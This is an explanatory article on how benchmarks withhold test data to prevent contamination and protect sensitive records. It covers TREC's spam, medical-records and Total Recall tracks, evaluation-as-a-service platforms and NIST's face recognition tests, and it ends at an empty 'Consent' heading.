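# Withheld test data: how shared benchmarks guard sensitive datasets and how AI test sets are kept out of training

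## Why test data is withheld, and from whom

A benchmark is a standard test for computer systems. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks, a rule for scoring the answers and, usually, a public table of results called a leaderboard. In machine learning, where a system learns from examples, a benchmark depends on keeping two sets of data separate. Developers, the companies or teams that build the systems, may use the training set however they like. The organiser, which runs the test, then ranks their systems on the test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A win on a leaderboard can redirect research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the rise of deep learning to a neural network that beat its rivals in 2012 on ImageNet,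 a benchmark for classifying images.

A held-out test set is a set of questions and answers that the organiser keeps away from the people who build AI systems and out of the data used to train them. Contamination occurs when test questions, answers or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) counts both accidental and deliberate inclusion as contamination, and explains why accidents now happen so easily. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text gathered from the web. Researchers also build many tests from web text, such as news articles and Wikipedia pages, and then post the finished tests online, where developers can collect them along with other training text.

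*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) describes another way test data can leak into training. Outsiders usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that sends their questions to the developer's servers, and in 2023 most developers reserved the right to train on whatever arrived. Testing such a model therefore discloses even unpublished questions to its developer.

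### The arithmetic of an inflated score

Take a model that can really answer 60% of questions of a certain kind, and a test of 200 such questions. Suppose 40 of them sat in the training data with their answers, and the model has memorised all 40. It gets those 40 right. On the other 160 it performs at its true level and gets 96 right. The total is 136 out of 200:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%

The gain is 8 points rather than 20 because the model would have answered 24 of the 40 correctly anyway. In general, if *a* is the true ability and *m* is the memorised share of the test, the score is *a* + *m*(1 − *a*). Weaker models therefore gain the most. Memorising the same 40 questions adds 14 points to the score of a model whose true ability is 30%, but only 2 points for a model at 90%.

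A second model that has memorised nothing and can answer 68% of the questions also scores 136 out of 200. The leaderboard score alone doesn't show a model's true level or how much of the test it memorised, and many combinations of the two give the same result. A model with a true level of 36% that has memorised half the test would also score 68%. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) give the example of two students who both score 92%, one of whom had the answer key. They write that as long as a leaderboard shows only the model and the score, "capability and leakage remain observationally equivalent".

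Fresh questions would help show which model is better, since the first should fall to 60% while the second stays at 68%. But even with 200 new questions, chance alone would move each score by three or four points either way, and the weaker model would still tie or win about one time in twenty.

Memorisation is also less predictable than the sum assumes. Deng and colleagues describe experiments in which language models memorised test data during training but did not consistently use it. An organiser who discovers 40 leaked questions therefore cannot correct a score by subtracting eight points. Organisers usually try to prevent leaks instead, by withholding some or all of the test data.

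### Two reasons to withhold

One reason to withhold test data is that publishing it would spoil the test. The other is that the content is sensitive, whether or not it is used as a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives both reasons when describing a testing programme it launched in July 2026. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) says that unreleased data removes the potential for contamination and also allows "the use of data where public distribution is undesired".

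Sensitive content may be personal, licensed or hazardous. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2015) lists patient records, company documents and tweets, which Twitter's terms of service forbade anyone to redistribute. It also lists search logs, which companies stopped giving to researchers after the internet company AOL came to regret releasing a batch in 2006. The law generally allows the distribution of anonymised medical records, but only software can anonymise them at scale, and the owners of the records usually do not trust it. A current example of hazardous content is a private set of prompts that Singapore's AI safety institute wrote to draw harmful answers out of a model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent trial that used these prompts.

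How test data should be protected depends on why it is withheld. A school arithmetic problem is harmless, so it only has to stay secret until the exam is over. Cruz and Aji (2026) rely on this in *LLM Olympiad*, where they propose sealing the problems, making every developer commit to a fixed version of its model, running all the models in one place, and then publishing everything. Hospital notes could not be published this way, because they are as private after the scoring as before. A test stays unspoiled if it is hidden from developers and from the programs that collect web pages for them, but medical records have to be hidden from almost everyone. Many test sets need both kinds of protection.

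### Who wants what

The people described in the data (patients, email senders, people in photographs) gain little from any particular leaderboard and bear the harm if records leak. The data owner, a hospital or a company, wants to know which system works best on its own problem without losing control of its files. According to NIST's *FAQs*, data owners in the NIST programme contribute a dataset and a task and get back careful measurements of leading models without having to run the evaluation themselves. Hanbury and colleagues add that companies can also spot people worth hiring among the entrants.

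The organiser wants a test that stays valid and that others adopt. According to Hanbury and colleagues, the rewards include citations and a say in what other scientists work on. The organiser is also responsible for any hole in the security. Developers want a good score and a fair comparison, and they have secrets of their own to protect, above all a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to copy the model. They also have reputations to protect, and Hanbury and colleagues observe that some well-known research groups enter only the contests they expect to do very well in.

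The public, including researchers who took no part, customers and regulators, relies on the scores but usually sees the least of how they were produced. Problems arise when one organization fills two of these roles. If a developer owns or pays for the test that ranks its own model, the test data may no longer be withheld from the developer in any meaningful sense.

### Levels of release

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) sorts benchmarks by access into public, public without labels (the answers), private with access for researchers, and private and closed. The cases in this field need a slightly finer scale, roughly from open to closed.

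| Level | Who can read the questions | Who can read the answers | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Anyone | Anywhere |
| Open but marked or encrypted | Anyone who uses the published key, if there is one | The same people | Anywhere |
| Released under contract | People who signed | People who signed, or only the organiser | The signatory's machines |
| Questions out, answers withheld | Anyone | The organiser | The developer's machines |
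| Software sent to the data | The organiser or data owner | The organiser or data owner | The organiser's machines |
| Neither side sees the other's assets | The evaluator | The evaluator | Sealed hardware |

Making a test fully public does not prevent leaks, but it lets outsiders help correct the test. Cruz and Aji describe how researchers cleaned up GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version. Mistakes in the test had hidden a real difference between the models, and outsiders could find those mistakes because they could read the questions.

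Marking and encrypting test files barely reduces outsiders' ability to check them. A canary string, a unique random text in the test files, lets a developer find the files and drop them from training data. Jacovi and colleagues recommend locking the files with a password and publishing it next to them, because programs that collect web pages in bulk will not enter it. They warn against ordinary compression without a password, since some of these programs unpack files automatically, and they suggest a licence that forbids adapted copies, so that nobody reposts the questions in plain text. All of these measures assume honest developers, as they admit, because a developer who wants to cheat can read the password too.

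A data use agreement is a contract that lets named people use a dataset on set conditions. It keeps the files off the open web and gives the owner someone to hold to account, but it does not physically prevent a signatory from copying the files or training on them. Outsiders can still run checks, though only if they sign.

Organisers can instead publish the questions, keep the answers, and score whatever entrants send in. This is easy to set up, but it fails in several ways. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the questions remain on the web, where a developer may collect them and pay someone to answer them without knowing that they belong to a test. Leaderboards also fall into disuse. For five datasets chosen at random from one institute's site, they found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose makers cited the dataset but never submitted to its leaderboard, using the openly available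 practice questions instead. Entrants can also learn a little about the hidden answers from each score they receive, which makes it possible to fit a system to the hidden test, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

In software-to-data evaluation, entrants submit their programs and never receive the test data. Hanbury and colleagues describe its use in VISCERAL, a European project on medical scans. Each team installed its software on a rented virtual machine with access to practice scans. At the deadline, the organisers locked the team out, took over the machine and connected it to the test scans. This protects private records well against the entrants, but it makes checking harder, first of all for the entrants. VISCERAL's participants complained of a loss of control because they could not look at the data, and an error that occurs only on the test data may not be noticed until the contest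 is over.

Few developers of commercial language models will hand over their weights, so the evaluator usually sends the test questions to the developer's API instead of receiving the model. The questions arrive there in plain text. They form a semi-private set, which is unpublished but has passed through the developer's servers. A developer may promise not to store the prompts, a policy called zero data retention, but Trask and colleagues note that such contracts and no-logging rules still rest on trust. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download them and test them on their own hardware.

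The most closed arrangement tries to remove the need for that trust. Trask and colleagues ran a Google model against private test questions inside a secure enclave, a processor mode that encrypts data in use, so that Google could not read the questions and the evaluators could not copy the model. This benefits both parties, but the public can check no more of the questions than before.

Outsiders can thus check less towards the bottom of the scale, which gives the curator more power. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) says private benchmarks "shift epistemic authority to the curator", who alone decides who takes the test, what is in it and how to score it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group that includes the United States, Britain and the European Union, gives conflicting advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*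 (2026). The guide recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination, but it also tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, which outsiders cannot do with a private set. Organisers can reduce the conflict by releasing a representative sample, as NIST suggests in its advice on cheating in AI evaluations.

### A private test in practice

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a test of language skill in 30 languages, from English to Dzongkha, built at the company RWS TrainAI. In one task, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In the other, it translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three other models judge how much of the meaning survived. The company keeps the live sentences and the notes that guide the scoring secret, but publishes the prompts, the construction method, the results for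 53 models and, for each language, some ten to twenty grammar items that were never in the live test.

The secrecy is only partial because every evaluation sends the sentences to the model's developer. Burkert and colleagues use no-training or zero-retention terms where a developer offers them, but some do not. Since the sentences never change, exposure grows with each new model. They argue that the damage is limited because the answers are not sent, so a developer that stored the grammar sentences would still need a professional linguist to identify which contain errors. This is reasonable, but a large developer can afford to hire linguists.

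The harder problem is checking the answers, because the headline scores are so low. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model reaches 0.36 on the grammar task and the median model scores −0.02. These scores could mean that the test is very hard or that some of its answers are wrong. The linguists picked the sentences that current models most often got wrong, which also tends to select mislabelled sentences, because a model that judges those correctly is marked wrong. Burkert and colleagues do have evidence that the labels are sound. The linguists cross-checked one another's work, and the same models score between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary errors, from sentences not picked for difficulty.

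They also argue that readers can trust the scores without seeing the items, because the automatic judges agree well with professional annotators. But that comparison used 300 translations in 12 languages and covers only the translation task. To assess the grammar labels, outsiders have only the project's own cross-checks and the published examples, and they cannot do for M-GATE what others did for GSM8K.

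## Tests on private email and hospital records

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly series of tests, run by NIST, for search engines and other software that handles text. It is divided into tracks, each with its own task. Traditionally, the organisers hand out a set of documents, entrants run their systems on it on their own computers, and the organisers score the output. Most organisers of such contests still worked this way in 2018, according to Hanbury and colleagues, largely because it takes so little effort. They also point to two weaknesses unrelated to privacy. Entrants receive the test documents, though not the answers, before the contest, and nobody can repeat the experiment later because the software stays with the people who wrote it.

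Private documents make the traditional method risky or impossible, and three TREC tracks dealt with this in different ways. In the Spam Track (2005 to 2007), entrants submitted their programs to be run on private mailboxes. In the Medical Records Track (2011 and 2012), entrants received hospital reports stripped of identifying details. In the Total Recall Track (2015), the organisers built a sealed virtual machine in which entrants' programs could search confidential files.

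### Spam filters on other people's mail

Anyone can collect all the email that reaches one person, but as Gordon Cormack explains in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006), getting permission to publish it from that person and everyone who wrote to them is nearly impossible. Cormack, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, coordinated the Spam Track and could either build an artificial collection and publish it or use real mailboxes and keep them private. The track did both, partly to find out how much difference the choice made.

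For this to work, people had to be able to run filters they had never seen before. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* describes the five commands that every filter had to support. "Initialize" started the filter. "Classify" gave it one message, and the filter had to return "spam" or "ham" (wanted mail) and a score for how spam-like the message looked. One of two "train" commands then gave the filter the correct answer, as an ideal user would, and the next message followed in order of arrival. "Finalize" shut the filter down. The organisers gave away the software that issued these commands, so entrants could test their filters themselves.

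The narrow interface also protected the mail, because filters had no access to outside resources during testing and needed to return only one classification and one number per message.

Three people supplied private mailboxes, known as Mr. X (49,086 messages), S. B. (7,006) and T. M. (170,201). The owners of the data ran the filters themselves. Entrants then received a public collection of 92,189 messages and had to run the unchanged filters on it. *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) kept that order two years later. Teams received the public mail only after they had submitted their filters, so they could not tune their entries to the public test either.

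The public collection started with email from Enron, the collapsed energy company, which a US regulator had released during an investigation. About 43,000 of the messages had reasonably complete headers, the lines that record a message's route. Only about 5% were spam, so the organisers added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005 and disguised them as mail delivered to Enron in 2001 and 2002, swapping in the names and addresses of Enron employees. To find giveaways, they examined what two filters had learned from the mixture. They removed a handful, including daylight saving time errors and incorrect server software versions.

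Cormack and Lynam had expected the forgery to produce large anomalies, but in their preliminary analysis, results on the public mail differed from those on the private mailboxes no more than the private mailboxes' results differed from one another. This supports using artificial data, although results varied a great deal among the private mailboxes. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a filter rated a random wanted message as more spam-like than a random spam message, so lower is better. Ranks are among about fifty filters.

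| Filter | Public mail | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jožef Stefan Institute, best entry | 0.019 (1st) | 0.069 (7th) | 0.285 (2nd) | 0.135 (1st) |
| Bogofilter, open source | 0.048 (9th) | 0.045 (1st) | 1.426 (14th) | 0.792 (21st) |
| IBM, first entry | 0.044 (8th) | 2.616 (40th) | 2.389 (23rd) | 0.161 (3rd) |
| Tony Meyer, first entry | 0.164 (16th) | 0.138 (14th) | 1.892 (18th) | 0.294 (9th) |

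The Slovenian institute's filter ranked near the top on every collection, though its error rate was 15 times higher on S. B.'s mail than on the public collection. IBM's filter did very well on the public mail and poorly on Mr. X's. It had a bug that made it fail on every message larger than 100 kilobytes. Private data alone would not have settled how good the filter was, since it ranked third on T. M.'s mailbox. It helped to have several mailboxes that differed in size, period and proportion of spam.

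The mailboxes also differed in how much spam got through. At its normal setting, Bogofilter missed 10% of the spam in the public collection, 7% in Mr. X's mailbox and 73% in S. B.'s. S. B. received only 775 spam messages, so the filter had few examples to learn from, which may explain part of the gap.

### Checking labels that outsiders cannot see

Labels on private email are hard for outsiders to check, as are the grammar labels in M-GATE, the private language test. The labels on Mr. X's email first came from his account's spam filter and the mistakes he had reported to it. Reviewing the labels showed that 421 messages marked as wanted mail were spam. A filter that caught them would have been marked wrong each time, which would have inflated the best filters' false alarm rates more than tenfold.

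The organisers used the filters to find such errors. They ran a filter over the mailbox, reread every message on which the filter and the label disagreed, corrected any wrong labels, and repeated the process with other filters. For S. B.'s mailbox they used at least one filter from each participating group, and so reread 95% of the spam and 15% of the wanted mail. Having the entrants' software thus gave the data owner some of the error checking that outside readers provide for public test sets. The method cannot catch a wrong label that matches every filter's result.

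It also made some error analysis possible. For S. B.'s mailbox, Cormack and Lynam published the kind of message behind each mistake, such as a personal letter, newsletter, mailing list message or automated notice. An entrant could learn, without reading anyone's correspondence, that a filter was losing personal letters, which matters much more than losing newsletters.

The arrangement was weaker where an entrant also held test data. Cormack and Lynam credit the T. M. mailbox to Tony Meyer, who entered four filters. Meyer had checked the labels by running his own filter over the mail until no errors remained, then checked them again with four open-source filters. He could have tuned his entries on that mailbox, and the first check would have missed any mistake that his filter shared with the labels. His first entry ranked 9th on his own mail and between 14th and 18th elsewhere. This is only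 weak evidence of an advantage, because the rank of IBM's filter varied much more across mailboxes that IBM had no such connection to. The track would still have been easier to trust if it had excluded the results of Meyer's filters on his own mail.

In *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack reports that the 2006 track used new mail from Mr. X and S. B. but none from T. M. The track also tested filters with delayed corrections, since real users read their mail in batches, and most filters did worse with the delay. S. B.'s mail was again the hardest to filter and a new public collection in Chinese was easy, but Cormack judged the results broadly consistent.

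By 2007, the TREC spam track used one private mailbox and one public collection (Cormack, 2007, *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*). That year the coordinators ran the filters on the private mail, and Cormack submitted his own filters for the first time. He discloses in the paper that he was both coordinator and participant, so readers can allow for a conflict of interest, but they can't rerun the test on the private mail.

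The public collections came with contracts. In an early rule against contamination, the standard TREC agreement for the 2005 mail forbade users to disclose information that would spoil it as a test. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* allows research use of 75,419 messages delivered to one server but forbids republishing the collection or any material part of it. The private mailboxes of 2005 stayed in escrow so that their keepers could test new filters on them later.

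### Hospital reports under contract

The Medical Records Track returned to distributing data. Systems had to find patients for a clinical study by searching hospital notes and listing the matching cases, best first. A topic might be "children with dental caries" or "adults under age 60 undergoing alcohol withdrawal". Voorhees and Hersh explain in *Overview of the TREC 2012 Medical Records Track* that much of what a doctor records is free text. It is full of abbreviations and mentions of symptoms the patient does not have, so matching words alone easily leads to errors.

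The University of Pittsburgh supplied one month of reports from several hospitals, 93,551 in all, with identifying details removed. They covered 17,264 visits, each one patient's stay. A typical visit had three reports, and the most for any visit was 415. To make patients harder to identify, the university also removed the links between visits by the same person.

This changed what the track could measure. Entrants could search only for single hospital stays, but someone planning a study wants to find patients, and the evidence about a patient may be spread over years of appointments. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Intrainstitutional EHR Collections for Patient-Level Information Retrieval*, argue that every known way of making records shareable similarly destroys or blurs connections between pieces of medical information.

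NIST (2011) told groups to obtain a "Letter of Participation" from the institute and then get the reports from the University of Pittsburgh, which gave them only to participants. The university's repository also required anyone who annotated the reports to deposit the annotations there, according to RRID's *Open Clinical Report Repository*, an entry in a registry of research resources.

Once entrants had the reports on their own machines, the organisers relied on their cooperation. NIST posted the 2011 topics on 15 June and wanted results by 16 August. On 20 July it dropped 845 report files from the test, but it could only tell entrants to ignore the copies they already had. Entrants also had to promise not to change their systems after looking at the topics, a rule the organisers could not enforce.

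The answers were safer than the reports because they didn't exist until physicians judged the visits, after the entries had arrived. In 2012 the physicians read every visit that any entry had placed in its top 15, and a quarter of the others ranked in the top 100. That came to 25,596 visits for 50 topics, shared among 25 physicians. Such a test set is expensive to make, and the cost is easier to justify if researchers can use it for years.

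Sharing the data seems to have helped. Twenty-four groups submitted 88 sets of results in 2012, and many had practiced on the 2011 topics and judgments. One group, from Dublin City University, ran the same basic search method on both years' topics. It ranked lower in 2012, which suggests that the other systems had improved. The best entry still relied on physicians at the US National Library of Medicine, who edited its search queries by hand. On average, about 7.5 of its first ten results were relevant, compared with 6 for the best fully automatic entry.

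Voorhees and Hersh announced that the track would pause in 2013 because they had no suitable collection of records, and it did not return. The registry listed the Pittsburgh repository as out of service on 17 July 2013, and in 2017 Wu and colleagues confirmed that researchers could no longer use it. NIST's *Overview* of the 2011 track states that the documents are not available to non-participants. The topics and scores still exist, but a newcomer cannot test a system on them, and the physicians' judgments are of little use without the reports they refer to.

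Not every medical collection ended this way. Researchers can still get the notes used in the i2b2 series of language-processing contests through a department at Harvard, and Harvard Medical School's *n2c2 nlp* credits them with hundreds of articles. These sets are much smaller, though, with at most 1,304 patient records each. A larger exception is MIMIC-II, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, which one series of medical contests also used. Wu and colleagues call it rare for a hospital's ethics board to approve the release of so many automatically de-identified records on such open terms. Because MIMIC-II covers mainly intensive care, it is a poor test of searching for other kinds of patient.

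### A sealed machine for confidential files

The Total Recall Track tested searches that must find nearly every relevant document, such as a lawyer's search for all the documents to hand over in a case or a researcher's review of every trial of a drug. According to Hanbury, Cormack and colleagues, the system received a topic and a collection, then submitted one document at a time to a server. Standing in for a human reviewer, the server immediately returned the correct judgment of whether the document was relevant. A good system found almost all the relevant documents while submitting as few others as possible.

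Like the Spam Track's, the loop alternates between classification and correction, so the program receives the right answer for every document it submits. If a program running on a confidential collection could communicate with its makers, it could send them both the files and the answers.

The organisers therefore developed a sandbox, a virtual machine closed off from the outside, in which a search system could work on sensitive documents without revealing them to the system's owners. The sandbox was also meant to protect entrants. It ran each system as a black box, so companies could be confident that nobody would easily work out how their product functioned. In the Spam Track, by contrast, participants had handed their programs over to the owners of the mailboxes.

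The track also accepted semi-automatic systems, in which a person helped to choose the documents. These systems could not run on a sealed machine because the person had to read the documents.

### The case for evaluation as a service

Hanbury and colleagues use the name "evaluation as a service" for software-to-data evaluation and for contests in which entrants reach the data only through a controlled interface. In VISCERAL, a European project on medical scans, the organisers also ran the submitted programs on scans that no radiologist had marked up. They merged the outputs into new labels, which were better than those of the best single program.

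TIRA, a platform used for contests on authorship and grammar, automatically seals off test runs. An entrant installs a program on a virtual machine and can try it on practice data. For the real test, TIRA copies the whole machine into a secure area with no internet connection, runs the program there and saves its output. It then deletes the copy so that private files don't leave on the machine's disk. A dishonest entrant could still extract test data by writing a program that hides pieces of it in the output. A program that writes long texts can hide much more than a spam filter that returns one word and one number.

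Apart from privacy, the strongest argument for collecting software is that organisers can run it again. The organisers of one group of TIRA contests, on plagiarism and disputed authorship, have collected more than 150 programs. When somebody builds a better test set, the organisers can run the old programs on it and compare them with new ones. They can't do this if teams submit only their programs' output. The extra work did not deter teams from entering, and more than 100 submitted software to the language-learning contests that moved to TIRA in 2015.

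Evaluation as a service also covers arrangements with no secret documents. The BioASQ contest gives systems newly published medical articles before librarians at the US National Library of Medicine have assigned subject headings to them. Entrants can read the articles in full, but the answers do not exist yet. The library took up ideas from the entrants and reported a 4.5% improvement in the accuracy of its indexing software.

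### What it costs

Entrants have to debug programs that fail on data they cannot see, so the Spam Track held a rehearsal. Thirteen groups submitted trial versions, and the coordinators ran them on sample mail, including 150 Enron messages, and reported any problems. The final round still needed deadline extensions, looser limits and patches to some filters. Practice data has to include unusual cases as well as typical ones, since adding one unusually large message to the rehearsal would probably have exposed IBM's bug, which went unnoticed.

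Computing costs move from the entrants to the organiser. The Spam Track's rules allowed two seconds per message, but the organisers did not strictly enforce the limit. One filter took 22 days to process Mr. X's 49,086 messages, or about 39 seconds each, and another took 12 days. These two filters were the only submitted entries that did not run on every mailbox. In 2006 the track tied the allowance to a filter's average speed. Modern entries need far more computing power. For one language contest on TIRA, single teams needed up to 190 gigabytes of memory, 18 processors and more than a terabyte of disk space. An organiser who cannot pay for this has to limit the size of the entries, and the results may then reveal little about the best systems available.

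Withholding the data harms error analysis most. A researcher who receives only a score knows how often the system failed but has to guess why. The breakdown of S. B.'s mistakes by type of message is a useful compromise, but the mailbox's owner or somebody else with access to it has to sort them. With hospital records, that means paying doctors. Each extra detail returned to entrants also discloses a little more about the private data.

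Finally, these tests depend on their hosts. Copyright doesn't allow the music contest MIREX to distribute recordings, so since 2005 it has accepted programs instead, which its principal organiser runs by hand. VISCERAL's management software was closely tied to Microsoft's Azure cloud. If a host loses its funding, staff or permission to hold the data, the test stops for everyone. Handing out the data doesn't remove this risk if newcomers must still apply to a single owner, as in the medical track.

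### Sending the software to hospitals

Privacy law restricts the sharing of health records, and de-identification breaks the links within them. Wu and colleagues therefore propose that each hospital build its own test set and keep it on its own servers. They leave sharing to a later stage, when outside systems could be run where the data is kept. Oregon Health & Science University and the Mayo Clinic built such collections in parallel. The Oregon collection covers 99,965 patients and about 6.3 million health-care encounters. Because the records never leave the hospital, the links between a patient's visits can stay intact, and a search can return patients instead of isolated hospital stays.

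TREC's physicians knew which records to read because dozens of competing systems had retrieved them. Under the proposal, a hospital works alone and has no competing systems to draw on, so Wu and colleagues simulate a contest by running several standard search methods and having medical staff judge the results. If the methods are too alike, the staff never see the patients that a different kind of system would have found, and the test undervalues that system. The hospital also has to supply the experts, since privacy rules out hiring strangers online to read the records.

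In the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a contest on breast-cancer screening, outside teams submitted packaged programs, and the organisers trained and scored them on mammograms that the teams could not download. A second test used screening images from Sweden. No single program matched the radiologists, but combining the programs with the radiologists' assessments gave better results than the radiologists' assessments alone.

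MedPerf, an open-source platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, spreads the testing over many hospitals. Each one downloads the packaged model, runs it on its own patients' data and sends back only the results. No central host has to hold the records, and a model that works in one hospital but fails in another is easier to spot. But every site needs suitable hardware and staff, and must prepare and label its data in the same way as the others, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the labels rather than the patients.

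## Government tests of face recognition

NIST, which runs TREC, also runs what is probably the longest-running large test on data that developers never receive. For years it was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). *Introduction to NIST FRVT*, by Paravision, a company that enters the tests, dates the programme to 2000. By 2012, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, developers were sending NIST compiled programs to run. NIST has since split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers recognising people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers other analysis of face images.

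Face recognition software turns a photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It then scores how similar two templates are. If the score reaches the threshold the operator has chosen, the system reports a match. One-to-one verification checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport, while one-to-many identification searches a database for a face. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that fall below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

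### One submission from start to finish

Entry is free and open to any organisation worldwide. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), NIST publishes all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its software, so it can't withdraw to hide a poor result. NIST agrees to protect the software as a business secret and to use it only for the test.

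The developer then writes its program to fit a published interface. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) lists the functions that a one-to-one entry must provide. One function loads the settings, another turns photographs into a template, and a third compares two templates and returns a score. The developer decides what goes into the template, so NIST doesn't need to know how the program works. Making a template should typically take no more than 1.5 seconds, and comparing two no more than a tenth of a millisecond. The file name includes a number that goes up with every submission, so readers can see how many times the developer has submitted.

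Developers encrypt and sign a compiled library, a file that a computer can run but people cannot easily read, and send it to NIST. They keep the source code. They must also include the program's output on a set of validation images that NIST shares with everyone. NIST runs the program on the same images and checks that it gets identical templates and scores. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka explain that these images are useless for training or testing and may not resemble those in the actual test. Validation catches installation faults like those that entrants in the Spam Track had, without revealing how well the program will do.

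NIST next times the program and runs the full evaluation on its own computers. The program may not contact a server or open any file that the interface does not allow. If NIST detects an attempt to do so, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes the organisation's reports. The 2017 test plan by Grother and Ngan, *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, also requires "stateless" behaviour, meaning that the same input must give the same output whatever the program has processed before. Unlike the filters in the Spam Track, a face recognition program may not learn from the test data.

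NIST publishes error rates for whole datasets and for particular groups of people, along with speed and memory use. It reissues its report whenever a new algorithm completes the test. The April edition of *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) was the fifteenth since June 2017. After an algorithm completes the test, its developer must wait four months before submitting again, up from three months in 2017.

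### Where the photographs come from

US agencies took or collected the photographs in the course of their work. The main collection for the 2018 one-to-many test held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. For a 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST used police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and photographs of travellers crossing the border. The first three kinds mostly meet the standards for official portraits, but the border photographs, which officials have to take quickly, do not. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supplied the border photographs in May 2019.

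The legal reasons for keeping the images closed vary. The US Immigration and Nationality Act makes State Department visa records confidential and restricts their use largely to administering and enforcing US law. NIST has also tested software on images of child sexual exploitation, and Grother and colleagues remind developers in the FAQ that possessing such images is illegal in most jurisdictions. Mugshots are less restricted, and the FAQ includes directions to a sample developers can obtain. Under the participation agreement, entrants gain no ownership of any data from the tests.

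### The 2019 study of demographic differences

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined whether error rates differ by sex, age, and race or country of birth. It tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

In the main experiment on false matches, the researchers compared each of 442,019 application photographs with 441,517 photographs of other people, running about 195 billion pairs through 126 one-to-one algorithms. They had set each algorithm's threshold on mugshots so that no more than 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people matched, and they kept that threshold fixed for everyone, as most real systems do. Application records give country of birth but not race, so the researchers used 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable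 stand-in for race.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. For example, when an algorithm from Imperial College London compared people of the same sex and country, it wrongly matched about one pair in 22,000 among Poles and one in 400 among Vietnamese. Across algorithms, rates were usually highest for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Rates were two to five times higher for women than for men. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

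Some algorithms were important exceptions. Several developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, although the study did not test causes. Some one-to-many algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, showed no detectable differences in false matches. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association argues that this last finding undermines claims of inherent bias. The finding does show that large gaps are avoidable, but most of the algorithms tested had them. Grother and colleagues declined to average the algorithms' results because a buyer normally uses only one algorithm. They said averaging them would be like averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Buyers could not look up every product because entry is voluntary, and Common Dreams (2019) reported that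 Amazon had not submitted its Rekognition software.

A study of volunteers could hardly have measured these differences across so many algorithms. Grother and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study with 363 volunteers. One photograph of each volunteer would give 65,703 pairs, and at a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, only about two pairs would match falsely, far too few to compare groups. If NIST's application photographs were spread evenly over 24 countries, two sexes and five age bands, each of the 240 groups would have about 3.4 million pairs and roughly 100 false matches.

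The agencies' records also included sex, age and country of birth. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) call this information "vital" to the 2019 study. Developers train on the large collections of faces from the web, so a test built from those photographs would risk contamination.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The tests continue. NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), updated in April 2025, still gives the four-month wait. New results appeared in July 2025, and Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported a pause in testing soon afterwards. NIST was publishing again by January 2026. The March edition of the one-to-one report included two first-time entrants and new algorithms from half a dozen returning developers, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1,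 ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Developers value the results partly as advertising. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the one-to-many test and presented it as proof of industry leadership. NIST's participation agreement allows companies to use their results this way if they state that NIST does not endorse any product.

NIST also runs a speaker recognition test on withheld recordings, with a similar ban on anonymous entry, and its 2026 programme for AI models relies on unreleased data too.

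### Consent

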